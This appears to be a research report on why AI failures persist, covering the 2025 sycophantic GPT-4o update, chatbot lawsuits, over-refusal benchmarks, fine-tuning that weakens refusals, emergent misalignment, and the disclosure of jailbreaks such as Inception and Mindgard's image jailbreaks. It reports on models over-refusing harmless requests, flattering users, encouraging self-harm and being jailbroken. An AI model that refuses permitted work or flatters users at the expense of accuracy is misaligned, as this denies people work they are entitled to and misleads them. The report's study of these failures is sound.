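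Meta told its rivals in an open letter that "we cannot do it alone". The letter isn't neutral evidence, because Meta has an obvious interest in binding them too. But the attorneys general also accepted terms that let Meta keep weaker limits until its competitors follow.

### A fault that users liked

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy. It is an unusual fault because the person it misleads may enjoy it. Researchers documented it in 2022 and 2023, and OpenAI discourages it in its published guide to how its models should behave.

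On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the first of OpenAI's two accounts of the episode. The second, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, was published on 2 May 2025 and describes in more detail how the update came to be released.

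The scores used to train the model were part of the cause. They combine several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of responses.

User feedback is often a useful signal, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a more agreeable answer. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

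In a made-up example of how this can happen, a candid answer scores higher on the main signal, but a flattering one gets more thumbs-up ratings.

| Answer | Main signal | User feedback | Combined score, 20% weight on feedback | Combined score, 40% weight on feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

Training favours the candid answer until feedback makes up about 29% of the total, and the flattering answer after that, so a model can learn to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should.

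In its first account, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People rate an answer soon after reading it, when praise feels good and bad advice hasn't yet done damage. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* similarly describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who rate them.

### Why OpenAI released the update

OpenAI's standard tests of the update's abilities and behaviour generally looked good before launch. The company also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version so that the company can compare it with the old one. Those users seemed to like the new version.

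The A/B test was badly suited to catching this fault. OpenAI judges such tests by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer, and how they use the product. Training had already rewarded the model for thumbs-up ratings, so a model that had learned to win approval by flattery would also do well in the test.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. But its launch checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users.

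OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and the impressions of a few experts. It released the update because the users who had tried it responded well, and later said this was "the wrong call".

OpenAI fixed the problem quickly. It finished the release on Friday 25 April, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its launch checks, give more weight to long-term satisfaction, and let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when A/B tests look good.

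The episode supports a limited version of the incentive argument. User approval affected both the training and the decision to launch, and it outweighed the doubts of people whose job was to notice problems. But OpenAI apparently didn't know how sycophantic the model was, and it withdrew the update within days of finding out. Both accounts come from the company, and neither gives figures for the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how strongly users preferred the update or whether it made them use ChatGPT more.

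State officials have since made a harsher accusation. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight states sued the company on 14 October 2026. The states cite some models' sycophancy and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI works to manipulate users and make them dependent. OpenAI's own account supports a weaker claim. The company counts usage patterns when it compares models, so a version that keeps people talking can look like an improvement. This doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the model to flatter people.

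Withdrawing the update ended this instance of sycophancy after about five days, but it didn't end this kind of failure, since the older version was only "more balanced". The lawsuits make allegations about particular conversations and don't measure rates, so they can't show how sycophantic the models of late 2026 are.

### Who pays when a chatbot is wrong

Anderson and Moore argue that the law should place liability on whoever can best manage the risk. With a chatbot, that could be the company that trained the model or the business that put the chatbot on its website. In an early Canadian case, the business had to pay.

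In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers could apply for the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket. But Air Canada didn't allow applications after travel, as another page on its website explained. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

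Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The order required only this payment. A year earlier, in February 2023, an employee had admitted that the chatbot's words were misleading and told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The ruling doesn't record whether it did. A payment of this size would hardly justify an expensive repair, though many similar claims might.

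The Air Canada case is weak evidence about the liability of AI developers. Air Canada never disclosed what kind of chatbot it used, and Moffatt used the chatbot before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it may have been an older type that gave prewritten answers. Air Canada could have corrected a prewritten answer itself, whereas only the supplier could have retrained a language model bought from another company.

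### Lawsuits against the developers

In the United States, people who blame a chatbot for serious harm have sued the developers, and the number of cases has grown quickly. As of 2 November 2025, the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2025) had found six product liability suits over chatbots, only one of them against OpenAI. The National Law Review reports that a California court put twelve cases against OpenAI under joint management in February 2026. In many of them, plaintiffs accuse the company of reinforcing delusions or suicidal thoughts, and of rushing ChatGPT to market without enough testing of its "sycophantic design". By 1 December there were 33 jointly managed cases, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026).

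Other suits are outside that group. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'* (2026) reported in November on a suit against Google over its Gemini chatbot and a 13-year-old girl. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reported that OpenAI failed to stop another suit. No court appears to have decided yet whether OpenAI is liable in any of them.

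In their suits, the eight states mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about the safety of its products. If the states win, such claims will become riskier to make. That would help with the "lemons" problem, because buyers could trust a safety claim more if the company might have to defend it in court.

The plaintiffs face several legal obstacles. Calvert (2026), in *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*, explains that courts must decide whether a chatbot is a product, which strict liability covers, or a service that delivers speech. If the US Constitution protects a chatbot's output as speech, most of these claims would probably fail. In one early ruling, a federal judge said she was "not prepared to hold" that Character.AI's chatbot output was speech, but the parties settled before a court issued a final decision on the question.

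Plaintiffs must also prove that the chatbot caused the harm, which is difficult in suicide cases because many things can contribute. The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, allege that ChatGPT validated his most self-destructive thoughts. OpenAI disputes the cause of his death and says ChatGPT directed him to crisis lines and other help more than 100 times. Both descriptions of the chatbot's responses could be accurate, since a safeguard can work in most of a model's responses and fail in others.

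### Whether the lawsuits changed any products

No judgment or settlement over a chatbot appears to have led to a documented change in the product, though companies have made changes while lawsuits were pending.

Character.AI lets people talk to invented characters. In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued the company over the death of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. According to Newser's *Teens Can Say Goodbye to AI Characters on Meta*, the company announced a ban on teenagers in autumn 2025. In January 2026 it moved to settle several of the suits, together with Google, which had licensed its technology and rehired its founders. Character.AI promised in a joint statement with the families' lawyers to continue its work on safety, but the ban was already in place.

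The suits probably contributed to the ban, though there was also pressure from the US Federal Trade Commission, which had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in September 2025. Legal pressure may also have influenced Meta. A week before it was due to stand trial over its apps' effects on children, it announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters.

Weak evidence suggests that Character.AI's changes worked. Kentucky's suit against the company describes conversations from 2025 in which characters encouraged self-harm. Oberoi tried to reproduce the behaviour in October 2026 and couldn't (*Character.ai chatbots encouraged self-harm, lawsuit alleges*, 2026), but one reporter's attempts can't rule out an occasional fault.

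Liability also does little to improve a company's behaviour once the company runs out of money. Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, blaming "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". It also had serious revenue problems. People with claims against a bankrupt company may recover little.

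Social media cases show that courts can force larger changes. On 6 August 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $567 million and change how young people use its platforms, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Meta's settlement with the attorneys general later that month gives an independent auditor access to its staff, systems and internal data. But both came long after Instagram and Facebook became popular with teenagers. Jennifer King of Stanford University told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers won't have "5-7 years to drag out" their plans for protecting children.

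### The case that customers already punish unreliable products

One objection is that unreliable products lose customers. A law firm fined for invented citations may choose another research tool. A business held liable for its chatbot's mistakes, as Air Canada was, has a reason to demand a better model from its supplier. AI companies also work hard to reduce errors. OpenAI has greatly reduced false claims in longer answers, and it withdrew the sycophantic GPT-4o update within days even though early users had liked it.

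Customer pressure to fix a fault is strongest when customers can see the fault and are harmed by it themselves. It is weaker when they would have to compare hundreds of outputs to notice the fault, or when the fault harms someone else. If incentives explain why failures persist, we would expect companies to fix visible faults that harm customers sooner than hidden faults that harm outsiders.

| Failure | Can customers easily notice it? | Who bears most of the harm? | What happened |
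|---|---|---|---|
| False claims in longer answers | Often, if they check | Users | Much rarer in newer OpenAI models |
| Sycophantic GPT-4o update | Yes, after the full release | Users | Withdrawn within days |
| Invented legal citations | Yes, if they check | Users, their clients and courts | Rarer than in 2023, but more common in GPT-5.1 than in GPT-4o |
| Prejudice triggered by dialect | Only by comparing many outputs | Job applicants, tenants and others | Still found in 2026 |
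| Inception jailbreak on Claude | Rarely | Possible victims of misuse | Apparently still worked 19 months after publication |
| Published jailbreak techniques for weapons and cyberattacks, on Claude and GPT | Rarely | Possible victims of an attack | No universal jailbreak found in July 2026 |

Most of the table fits the prediction, but two rows don't. Models still invent legal citations, even though lawyers can check them and have strong reasons to want them correct. Anthropic and OpenAI have greatly improved protection against weapons jailbreaks, though their customers gain little from it. The companies may expect a disaster to bring regulation or ruin their reputation, or their staff may simply want to prevent one. Grok's developer faces much the same market and laws, but Grok 4.5 had hundreds of universal jailbreaks in the same tests. Market incentives can't explain that difference unless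 companies weigh the same risks very differently.

The table also can't fully separate weak incentives from technical difficulty. Prejudice triggered by dialect is hidden from customers, but it is also hard for developers to measure and remove. The Inception jailbreak separates the two better. If the report that it still works is accurate, low priority is a more likely reason than difficulty. Some companies also exclude jailbreaks from their bug bounties, which also suggests low priority.

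## The case that fixing one failure causes others

A company may also leave an old fault alone because the repair would do more harm, and this can be the right decision if the fault does little damage. Filters block some legitimate requests, retraining can change other behaviour unintentionally, and a new version can break software that customers built on the old one.

A Google spokesman made this argument about Google Photos, saying that the benefit of a gorilla label didn't outweigh the risk. Researchers seldom argue against a fix outright, but they have measured the side effects. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model that refused every request would be perfectly harmless but useless. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) tested 32 models and concluded that, for most of them, greater safety comes with more refusals of harmless requests.

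### What a filter costs

Even a very accurate safety classifier can block far more harmless messages than harmful ones, because harmful messages are rare. Suppose a chatbot receives a billion messages, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. If its classifier catches 99% of the harmful messages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of the rest, it will block 99,000 harmful messages and about 5 million harmless ones.

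| | Harmful messages | Harmless messages |
|---|---|---|
| Received | 100,000 | 999,900,000 |
| Blocked | 99,000 | about 5 million |
| Let through | 1,000 | about 995 million |

The classifier blocks roughly 50 harmless messages for each harmful one. If each wrong block wastes ten cents' worth of a user's time, the total cost is about $500,000, or $5 for each harmful message stopped. That is worth paying to stop requests for help with a biological weapon, but not to stop requests for rude jokes.

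Catching the last few harmful messages costs much more. Suppose a stricter setting catches 99.9% of harmful messages but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. It stops 900 more harmful messages and blocks another 5 million harmless ones, which comes to about $560 for each extra harmful message stopped. A company could reasonably decide to let those 900 through. The benefit may be even smaller, because people who want a harmful answer can reword the request and try again.

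### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal means refusing a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. Röttger and colleagues wrote 250 safe questions that sound like dangerous ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" Llama 2, an open model from Meta, fully refused 38% of them and partly refused another 22%. GPT-4 fully refused 6.4%. The team attributed the refusals to models being too sensitive to particular words.

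Llama 2's standing instruction caused part of its excessive refusal. Without it, full refusals of safe questions fell to 14%, and Meta dropped the instruction after this and other criticism. A small model from the French company Mistral refused almost none of the safe questions but also answered very dangerous ones. When Röttger and colleagues added a safety instruction, the model gave fewer unsafe answers, but its full refusals of safe questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

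Cui and colleagues built a harder test from about 1,300 prompts that several leading models had refused, although a panel of models judged them safe. Models that refused more toxic prompts tended to refuse more of these safe ones too (a rank correlation of 0.89). Over three successive versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI reduced over-refusal from 57% to 38% and then 13%, but apparently made the model worse at refusing toxic prompts, of which the last version refused only 62%.

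The same fix can also increase refusals of harmless prompts much more in one model than in another. When Cui and colleagues instructed GPT-3.5 Turbo to be both helpful and safe, its refusals rose by about 35 percentage points for toxic prompts and 55 for harmless ones. For Mistral Large, the increases were about 20 and 10 points.

Newer models do better on these tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) reports that none of six models from August 2026 refused more than 2.8% of the safe questions from *XSTest*. The table compares results on the harder set.

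| Developer | Model in the 2024 study | Safe prompts refused | Model in August 2026 | Safe prompts refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% |
| Google | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 19.3% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 6.7% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.9% |

Cui and colleagues chose prompts that models of the time refused, which inflates the older figures, and the two studies graded answers differently. The drops in refusals at Anthropic and Google are still large. The 2026 figures for Google and OpenAI leave out blocks by separate filters, which were rare. But for Claude Opus 5, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts and the model itself refused another 6.2%, so retraining the model to be less cautious would do little to reduce the total.

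Over-refusal can still be severe on closely guarded subjects. In *RefusalBench* (2026), a test of biology research prompts, Claude Opus 4.7 refused harmless prompts 91.7% of the time, while Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of all prompts. The Claude figure comes from only 12 harmless prompts, asked five times each, so it may not hold for biology questions in general, but it suggests that Claude's protection against weapons requests also blocks some harmless requests from biologists.

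Users of the Gemini app complained of stricter filters after an update in late August 2026. According to The AI Downside's *Gemini's Stricter Filters Are Refusing Harmless Prompts* (2026), one user said the app had blocked a question about converting a document to Markdown, a simple text format. The blog is anonymous, and its evidence comes from forum posts and app reviews, which can't show how often the app refused harmless prompts.

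### Gemini's historical pictures

Google's best-known overcorrection was an attempt to avoid bias. In February 2024, it gave the Gemini app a tool that could draw people. Google had tuned the tool to vary the people it drew because, as Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, someone who asks for a picture of football players may want to see a range of people.

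Gizmodo (2024) reported that the tool then drew Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and apparently refused some requests for pictures of white people. Google stopped the tool from drawing people about three weeks after the launch.

Raghavan, a senior vice president at Google, said the tuning had not accounted for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong. He also said the model had become much more cautious than Google intended, so it refused harmless prompts. Google's attempt to prevent one kind of biased picture had led to historical falsehoods and unnecessary refusals.

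This doesn't show that the original bias was impossible to correct safely. Testers who asked for a few dozen historical scenes would probably have noticed the problem before the launch. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, promised staff better testing and launch procedures in a note quoted by Michigan Public (2024), so he evidently thought Google could have caught the problem.

### How retraining changes other behaviour

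A language model uses the same weights for many tasks. Training it on examples of one behaviour adjusts those weights to improve its score on the examples, which can also change other behaviour. The developer won't see those changes in the score unless the examples cover that behaviour too. For instance, each change in the sycophantic GPT-4o update had looked beneficial on its own.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared two versions of GPT-4 released three months apart.

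| Test | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly says whether a number is prime | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Answers opinion survey questions | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers sensitive questions that it should refuse | 21.0% | 5.0% |
| Answers the same questions when the user adds a popular jailbreak | 78.0% | 31.0% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered and passes its tests | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| Writes code that passes once testers remove any extra text | 52.0% | 70.0% |

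The June version resisted the jailbreak better and wrote better code. But it put formatting marks around the code even when users asked for code only, so programs that ran its output directly would fail.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study mistook a change in behavior for a loss of ability. The study's first version had tested only prime numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor tested the models on 500 composite numbers (numbers that aren't prime) without small factors. They found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite", so neither could really tell whether a number was prime.

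Chen and colleagues later used 500 primes and 500 composites, which gave the figures in the table. Always guessing "prime" would score only 50% on this set, so the March model must have done something more, though not necessarily much more. About two-thirds of the composites in the range they used are even or end in 5. A model that looked only at the last digit to rule out these numbers, and called all the rest prime, would score about 84%, as GPT-4 did in March.

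A second task in the paper better separates a model's habits from its ability. Chen and colleagues asked the models to count "happy numbers", a puzzle that needs only simple arithmetic. When they asked for just the answer, the March version was right 27% of the time and the June version 32%. When they told the models to work step by step, the March version reached 83.6% and the June version only 35.2%, because the June version gave just an answer instead of working through the steps.

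Narayanan and Kapoor were therefore largely right that the change was in the model's behavior. But customers who relied on the old behavior still got far more wrong answers, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that a change in behavior can affect users in much the same way as a loss of capability. The study is weaker evidence that a fix caused the change. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had strengthened GPT-4's safety measures, which could explain why it also stopped answering opinion surveys, but OpenAI didn't disclose what it had changed.

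Experiments on open models can show cause and effect, because researchers control the training. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) made 138 versions of eight models by fine-tuning them (training a finished model further) on harmless data. In 84 of these versions, the share of harmful requests that the model carried out rose by at least 10 percentage points.

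The type of training data made a large difference. One Llama model refused to explain how to rob a bank. After training on 1,600 ordinary instructions and answers, it started to plan the robbery, but after the same amount of training on school maths problems instead, it still refused. Training on the ordinary instructions weakened refusals in all seven models tested, typically by 22 points.

Cao and colleagues then looked for the cause inside the models. They built a probe, a simple statistical rule that separates harmful from harmless requests by a model's internal activity, and applied it unchanged to the 138 fine-tuned versions. At the end of the user's request, the probe worked almost perfectly in all of them. At the last step before the reply begins, the gap between harmful and harmless requests had shrunk to 38% of its original size in the typical model with weakened refusals, compared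 with 87% in the others.

The models thus still had the information that a request was harmful, but it had less effect on how they began their replies. This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mainly affects the first few words. A company, or a customer adapting a model for its own use, can therefore weaken an old fix while training the model to do something unrelated. The experiments covered models much smaller than the leading commercial ones, so the size of the effect in those larger models is unknown.

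Training can also make a model worse far outside the subject it covers. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, can cause broad misalignment on unrelated tasks, which they named emergent misalignment. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar experiment, in which training on risky financial data raised a Llama model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty while it ran reduced the share to between 21% and 24%.

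These experiments show how far the effects of narrow training can spread, but they used bad training data, so they don't show that a well-meant fix would do the same. The effects spread unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity before the training could help predict which answers would get worse. If such predictions also work for ordinary fixes, developers could test the most likely side effects first.

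A study at Google examined something closer to a real correction, since developers often train chatbots not to claim that they are conscious. Greene (2026), in *Google’s Paradigms of Intelligence team says safety features make Gemini less ‘spiritual’*, reports that this training also seemed to make some small open models less likely than people to attribute minds to other beings.

### Why customers keep old versions

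Businesses that build software on a model adapt their instructions and code to how that model behaves. In June 2023, GPT-4 began adding formatting marks around the code it wrote. The code itself was better, but the marks would have broken some programs that relied on the model. Willison (2023) asked how developers could build dependable software on a platform that changes in "completely undocumented and mysterious ways every few months".

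Upgrading a model can also remove a protection. According to Fngi's developer guide, *Day 11｜Gemini API Safety Settings 實測全解* (2026), adjustable safety filters were on by default for outside developers in older Gemini models but are off by default in the Gemini 2.5 and 3 series. A team that never set the filters itself would lose them by moving to a newer model, though some built-in protections, such as those for child safety, would remain.

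Customers can avoid such surprises by testing each new version, but this takes a lot of work. Suppose a business uses a model for 50 tasks and wants to show, with 95% confidence for each task, that the failure rate is below 1%. It needs about 300 runs per task without a failure, or 15,000 responses in total, and someone has to grade them all.

Comparing average scores would take less work but would miss many changes. GPT-4's score on a US medical exam fell only from 86.6% to 82.4% between March and June 2023, but 12.2% of its answers changed. The June version corrected some errors and made new ones, so a customer who relied on particular answers would have had to check them one by one.

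Staying on an old model version is often easier than updating, but it keeps old faults in use. In 2023 OpenAI kept dated versions available for only a few months, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticised because it forced customers to update regularly. OpenAI is supporting the August 2024 version of GPT-4o for more than two years, which spares customers some retesting but means any fault in that version can do harm for longer.

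### Telling a real cost from an excuse

A company can say that a fix would cause side effects without having measured any. A given classifier can usually catch more harmful messages only by blocking more harmless ones, but a better classifier or a better-trained model can make fewer mistakes of both kinds. Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much safer than the last version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and that both refused about 12% of the hard but safe prompts.

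Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open models and found almost no correlation between refusing harmless prompts and giving unsafe answers to harmful ones (r = −0.03).

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Unsafe answers to harmful prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |

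This seems to contradict the correlation of 0.89 in the 2024 study, but the two teams measured different things. Cui and colleagues counted refusals of toxic prompts, whereas Al Hasan and Biswas also gave credit for safe answers, so a model could score well without refusing. Al Hasan and Biswas's result is less certain, because the two models that graded the answers often disagreed about which were harmful.

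Leading commercial models don't fit a simple trade-off either. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused about twice as many hard but safe prompts as GPT-5.6 Sol in Jordan's test, yet FAR.AI found hundreds of universal jailbreaks for Gemini and none for GPT. Gemini's weaker security therefore did not come with fewer refusals for its users. The two tests cover different subjects, though, so Google might still face a steep trade-off on weapons and cyberattacks.

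Side effects are an especially poor excuse for leaving the Inception jailbreak unblocked. A filter for its exact wording would block almost no ordinary messages, because hardly anyone would type that text by chance.

Companies could settle many of these cases by publishing evidence. For a filter, they could report how many harmful and harmless messages it blocks at several settings, using a sample of real traffic and counting the model's own refusals separately. For retraining, they could report how the rejected version did on the original fault and on a fixed set of other tasks, with enough detail for outsiders to see which answers changed. A company that held back a fix because of its side effects should already have most of these figures.

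Google appears not to have published either of the two numbers that would be enough to judge its argument about Google Photos: how often its current software would mislabel a person if the company restored the gorilla label, and how many searches fail because of the block.

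## The case that reports reach no one who has to act

A company can weigh a fix against its side effects only if the report reaches someone whose job is to decide whether to fix the fault. On this view, many old failures persist because nobody has that job. A user who finds a fault has no standard form for reporting it, may break the company's terms by testing it further, and has no neutral body to turn to if the company doesn't answer.

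Longpre and colleagues (2025) made the fullest version of this argument in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. Companies rely mainly on their own staff and approved contractors to find flaws, but many flaws appear only once millions of people use a model. Shayne Longpre told Stanford HAI that AI companies' means of finding and fixing flaws lag "far behind other fields, like cybersecurity and software development". The team proposed three remedies:

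- *A standard flaw report.* It would contain what a developer needs to reproduce the fault and rank it against others.
- *Legal protection for testers.* Many companies' terms discourage outsiders from probing their models, and someone who does so in good faith can lose their account or face a lawsuit.
- *A Disclosure Coordination Center.* It would give developers a shared channel for reports and keep a public record of known flaws and of what each developer did about them.

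The coordination centre is the most ambitious of these. Models trained on similar data or built in similar ways often share flaws, so a report to one company may concern several others. The Inception jailbreak, for example, worked on chatbots from eight companies.

### How software companies handle reports

Software security already has most of what Longpre and colleagues want. Its standard procedure is coordinated disclosure, which usually runs as follows:

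1. Someone finds a flaw and reports it privately to the developer. If several developers are affected, or one doesn't answer, a body such as the CERT Coordination Center can contact them.
2. The developer confirms the flaw, finds the code responsible and writes a patch, which is a change that removes the flaw.
3. The developer releases the patch in a numbered version and publishes a warning that lists the affected versions. The flaw also gets a CVE number, a public identifier that everyone can use for it.
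4. Users install the new version, and anyone can check which version a machine is running.

Public software projects often repair reported security flaws within weeks. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (Przymus, Fejzer and colleagues, 2025) examined about 62,800 repairs and found a median time of 34 days. A flaw had a 20% chance of remaining unrepaired after 150 days. The true times are longer, because the study excluded repairs that took more than a year.

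Some flaws take much longer to become public. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) started with 20,951 flaws that had left traces in a project's development records before their official publication. In 15.4% of cases, the gap was at least a year. In the 94 slow cases that the team examined closely, the median time to a patch was only 9 days, but the median time to publication was 619 days. Many developers had fixed the flaw without telling anyone, so users had no particular reason to install the new version. In six of the 94 cases, the flaw became public before there was a patch.

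Android apps have the worst record. In *Okara*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that 22% of 37,349 apps don't properly check a server's certificate, the digital document that proves its identity. An attacker on the same network can pose as the server and read or change what these apps send. Researchers have warned about this flaw for more than a decade, and the fix is well known.

Yang and colleagues measured persistence by collecting up to five years of old versions of 100 affected apps and testing one version from each three-month period. The median app was vulnerable for 1,384 days, almost four years, or 92% of the time its available versions covered. Only 13% of the apps ever received a fix, and in 39% of cases the flaw came back after a repair.

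The last two figures seem to conflict, because a flaw can return only to an app that once fixed it. Flaws returned an average of 0.61 times per app, or 61 times in all, and no more than four times in any one app. Thirteen apps could therefore account for at most 52 returns. The 13% probably includes only apps in which the fix lasted.

The study may also overstate persistence. The team chose apps it already knew had the flaw, which favours long-lived cases. Some of the flaw's apparent returns may also be testing errors. At its best setting, the team's tool caught only about 90% of the apps that people had found vulnerable by hand. If it missed the flaw in one version and caught it in the next, the team would have recorded a repair and a return that never happened.

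Even so, the study is strong evidence that reporting channels aren't enough. These flaws have a known remedy and established ways to report them, yet they often last as long as the app does. One reason is that 41% of them come from third-party code. An app developer who receives a report about one of these flaws didn't write the faulty code, much as an airline that receives a complaint about its chatbot may be unable to retrain the model.

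### Where the procedure breaks down for AI

Coordinated disclosure depends on the developer being able to tell whether a flaw is fixed. A software patch usually changes identifiable lines of code, and the developer can add an automatic test that fails if the flaw returns. An AI company that blocks a jailbreak may have stopped only one wording, or made the failure ten times rarer. If the finder then succeeds with a slightly different prompt, the finder can call it the same flaw and the company can call it a new one, because the field has no agreed rule for deciding whether two prompts expose the same flaw.

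Users of a chatbot that runs on a company's servers also have no new version to install. This is partly an advantage, because the company can protect every user at once, whereas software users may put off an update for months. But outsiders can't see whether or when the company changed anything. With open models, users can see which version they have, but the developer can't change copies already downloaded.

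A flaw that affects several companies needs a repair at each one, and their safeguards may differ. Some companies do coordinate. Meserole (2026), who directs the industry-supported Frontier Model Forum, told a US congressional subcommittee in June that the group had set up an information-sharing mechanism. The forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. But of the seven companies that the CERT Coordination Center notified about Inception, three (DeepSeek, Mistral and X) aren't members. The person who found a flaw and the public also don't learn from a channel between companies what any of them did about it.

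### Mindgard's reports to OpenAI

In May 2026 the British security company Mindgard told OpenAI that ChatGPT could be made to produce gory and sexualised images. Its researchers had slightly altered a prompt that people were sharing online for comic effect. Mindgard got only an automated reply, according to a BBC report republished by MyJoyOnline. The researchers believe OpenAI then tried to block the prompt, but they got around the block easily.

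OpenAI took further action after the BBC contacted it. It said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt", but Mindgard made more small changes and still got disturbing images. Something similar had happened after an earlier finding that ChatGPT could produce fake nude images of real people. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but Mindgard showed the BBC a new image made by another method.

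The sequence suggests that a journalist's question achieved more than a researcher's report. But if Mindgard is right about the early attempt to block the prompt, someone at OpenAI had either read the report or noticed the prompt on their own. A better channel would have given Mindgard an answer from a person and perhaps a chance to test the repair before OpenAI announced it. It wouldn't have shown OpenAI how to stop the variants, and the BBC's attention didn't either. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it gains from showing that problems remain, though BBC journalists did see some of the images.

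In July Mindgard reported a jailbreak that made Grok produce sexual and violent images. Grok's developer, SpaceXAI, didn't respond to reporters' questions. According to Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026), a video showed the jailbreak still working for the researchers the weekend before publication, but Grok repeatedly refused when Axios tried the prompt. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. Both accounts can be true, because a short test often misses a prompt that works only some of the time. A company employee who relies on a short test could close a valid report for the same reason.

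In several of the best-known cases, the company clearly heard about the fault. Google answered the "gorilla" complaint within hours, Anthropic knew of Inception, and no AI company can have missed the news about invented court cases. Lost reports can't explain why those failures lasted. The most that can be argued is that they lasted because nobody outside the company could check what it had done or require it to act.

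### What bug bounties cover

Companies can pay outsiders to report flaws, but their bug bounties exclude many of the longest-lasting failures. When OpenAI (2026) launched its public Safety Bug Bounty in March, it excluded jailbreaks. The program accepts prompt injection that hijacks a user's agent only if the attack causes harm and works at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easier to check, but it excludes less reliable attacks, which are still dangerous if an attacker can repeat them.

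OpenAI considers other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and the finder can identify "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A biased answer or an invented citation would rarely qualify, because these faults seldom have a discrete fix.

Google's programme is narrower in some respects. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reported in October 2025 that the programme excludes prompt injection, jailbreaks and alignment issues, though Google encourages researchers to report them anyway.

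Some companies run separate programmes that pay for jailbreaks on the most dangerous subjects. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak that got the model to answer five questions about biological safety. Anthropic opened an invitation-only programme in May 2025 to test the classifiers that protect Claude Opus 4. It also accepts reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people find on social media or other public sites.

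| Programme | Accepts | Excludes |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, public | Reliable prompt injection against agents, other harmful actions by agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account controls | Jailbreaks |
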